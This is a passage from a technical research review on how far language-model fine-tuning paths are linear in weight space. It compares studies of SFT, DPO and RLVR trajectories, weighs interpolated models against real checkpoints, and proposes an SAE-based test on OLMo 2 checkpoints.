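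The later stages are small only in distance. Shiromani also compared each update's effect on next-token probabilities with that of a random weight change of the same size. SFT updates had about 5 times the effect of random ones, and DPO updates had between 378 and 22,570 times the effect. A path can therefore look almost perfectly straight in weight space even when a tiny bend near the end has a large effect on behavior.

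### How straight the paths are within a stage

The best evidence for straight paths comes from RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks the answers. Wang and colleagues studied 12 such runs on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They fitted a straight line to each weight's values over training and measured the fit with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect fit. The median $R^2$ was between 0.73 and 0.87 in the RL runs, but only 0.43 in an SFT run.

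A weight that drifts at random with no trend has an average $R^2$ of about 0.44. The RL weights clearly scored higher than that, but the SFT weights did not. However, the SFT run used a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the RL runs, so the type of training may not be the only cause of the difference. $R^2$ also falls when a weight changes speed, so a perfectly straight path can score below 1.

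The same study found that the activations of selected neurons changed almost linearly in every layer except the first. On its own, this would suggest that few features appear and then disappear during RL. But Park and colleagues found that attention heads kept gaining and losing importance during RL, so near-linear averages may hide changes in individual mechanisms.

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen models for 500 steps, saved every step, and looked for the single direction that best captures each weight matrix's path. The full path was curved, but progress along the best direction was nearly linear, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices. Models rebuilt from this direction alone scored almost as well on math as the true checkpoints.

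The linear fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method picks the direction that captures as much of the path as possible. If millions of weights drifted at random for $T$ steps, progress along that direction would follow $\sin(\pi t / 2T)$, which a straight line fits with an $R^2$ of about 0.96. That direction would also account for about 84% of the variation along the top five, compared with the 81% that Wei and colleagues report for one representative matrix.

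The better evidence comes from predicting later results, since random drift can't be extrapolated. Models extrapolated from the first 75 steps to step 500 scored 71.6% and 85.6% on MATH, compared with 71.5% and 85.5% for the models actually trained that long. But predictions further ahead sometimes failed badly. For Qwen3-8B, a model extrapolated from 50 steps to step 1,000 scored 22.7%, compared with 73.9% for the base model.

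Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration*, found less regularity. They fitted straight lines to the main component of each weight update over 10 checkpoints and used them to predict the next five. For more than half of the updates, the line predicted worse than a constant equal to the average. The test is strict because weights may move little over five checkpoints, but the result suggests that many parts of the path bend.

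Some work on "rank-one" updates describes the total change in the weights rather than the path between the endpoints. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, kept only the largest component of the total change in each weight matrix, which is one column of numbers multiplied by one row. After rescaling, this recovered about 99% of the reasoning gains from RL. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that RL updates use nearly the full rank of each matrix. Both results can be true if the other components matter little for reasoning tests. A straight path can produce a change of any rank.

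Cai and colleagues found no rank-one pattern in SFT or distillation, whose updates were 10 to 100 times larger than those from RL. Gemma 3 and the small Qwen3 models were trained partly by distillation, so we can infer little from the RL results about most of the distance between their base and chat models.

A model's final weights don't determine the path that training took to reach them. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares ordinary RL with a procedure that first trains a model to answer without written reasoning. In a projection of the weights, the model trained with the second procedure moved through a larger region but ended close to the model trained with ordinary RL.

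### Mixtures compared with true checkpoints

A few studies have compared constructed models with real ones from the middle of training. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of a model's fine-tuning data came from each category, such as each type of news. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on 40 known mixtures from each of four datasets, then built 15 interpolated models between each pair of endpoints. Using these models and a trained predictor, they estimated the shares with an average error of 0.047 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2. Using real checkpoints instead raised the errors to 0.074 and 0.121.

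The paper suggests that interpolation works better because it removes the noise of real training. This makes the interpolated models useful for this task, but also makes them different from the checkpoints they replace. Each run used a fixed data mixture, so there was no order of events to recover. The paper leaves open whether the method would work for a chat model trained in several stages.

*Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series* (2024) trained models on successive years of scientific papers. Averages of an earlier and a later model performed about as well on three tasks as the real 2014 model. The gap between the averages and the real model tended to grow when the two averaged models were further apart in time, but not significantly.

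These studies, like the comparison by Wei and colleagues, compare task scores or estimates of the training data, but two models can get the same score with different features. Real checkpoints also give a reason to doubt that intermediate states can be reconstructed from the endpoints. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) tracked internal measurements across eight checkpoints of each of several models, including Pythia and OLMo. It scored how directly each measurement moved from its first value to its last, with 1 meaning that it never reversed. The median was 0.72 for an effect on the model's output and 0.46 for a reconstruction error, so reversals were common. These were pretraining checkpoints, and the measurements might move more directly during post-training.

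### A test on internal features

OLMo 2 1B would be a good model for the missing test. It has public SFT and DPO versions and 13 checkpoints from its RL stage, one every 200 steps. Researchers could set these aside, interpolate between the base and final models, and then compare each true checkpoint $\theta_t$ with the closest point on the line:

$$a_t = \frac{(\theta_t - \theta_0) \cdot (\theta_T - \theta_0)}{\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert^2}$$

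This favors interpolation, because someone with only the endpoints couldn't calculate $a_t$. The test should also cover single stages, for example by interpolating between the DPO model and the model at the end of RL.

To compare features, researchers could train one SAE on activations from all the checkpoints, so that it has latents for features that exist only partway through training. They would then run the same conversations through each checkpoint and its interpolated substitute and compare the strength of every latent. The most informative latents would be those that are stronger or weaker at a checkpoint than at both endpoints, by more than measurement noise. Interpolation can recover transient changes if the substitutes reproduce these latents, but not if they match only the latents that rise or fall steadily.

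Reruns would show how close a match to expect. Shiromani repeated this model's DPO stage twice with the data in different orders, and both runs ended at a distance from the SFT model within 1% of the released model's. A substitute checkpoint would be good enough if its features were at least as close to the true checkpoint's as those of a rerun at the same step.

Researchers could first try an easier test on an Olmo 3 model in which the influence of a source's methods dipped after DPO and recovered during RL. They could interpolate between the SFT and RL models and check whether any mixture shows the dip. This would test behavior rather than features, but a clear failure to reproduce the dip would count against interpolation.

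*Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) proposes measuring how curved a path is by subtracting the direct distance between start and end from the total distance between successive checkpoints. In the two-weight example, the result is $2 - \sqrt{2} \approx 0.59$ for both training routes, although the feature forms on only one of them. A large value is therefore a reason not to use the straight line between the endpoints, but it doesn't show what happened in training that is absent from that line.

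Interpolating between the endpoint weights would be a fair substitute for the missing checkpoints within a single training stage if two conditions held for similar models with public checkpoints. First, the true checkpoints would have to be no further from the interpolation line than reruns are from one another, both in weight distance and in effect on the output. Second, the interpolated models would have to reproduce the features that peak or dip partway through the stage. RL with verifiable rewards seems the stage most likely to meet both conditions. Interpolating all the way from base to chat is much less promising because that span includes SFT or distillation, and if the developer averaged several runs, there is no single path to approximate.
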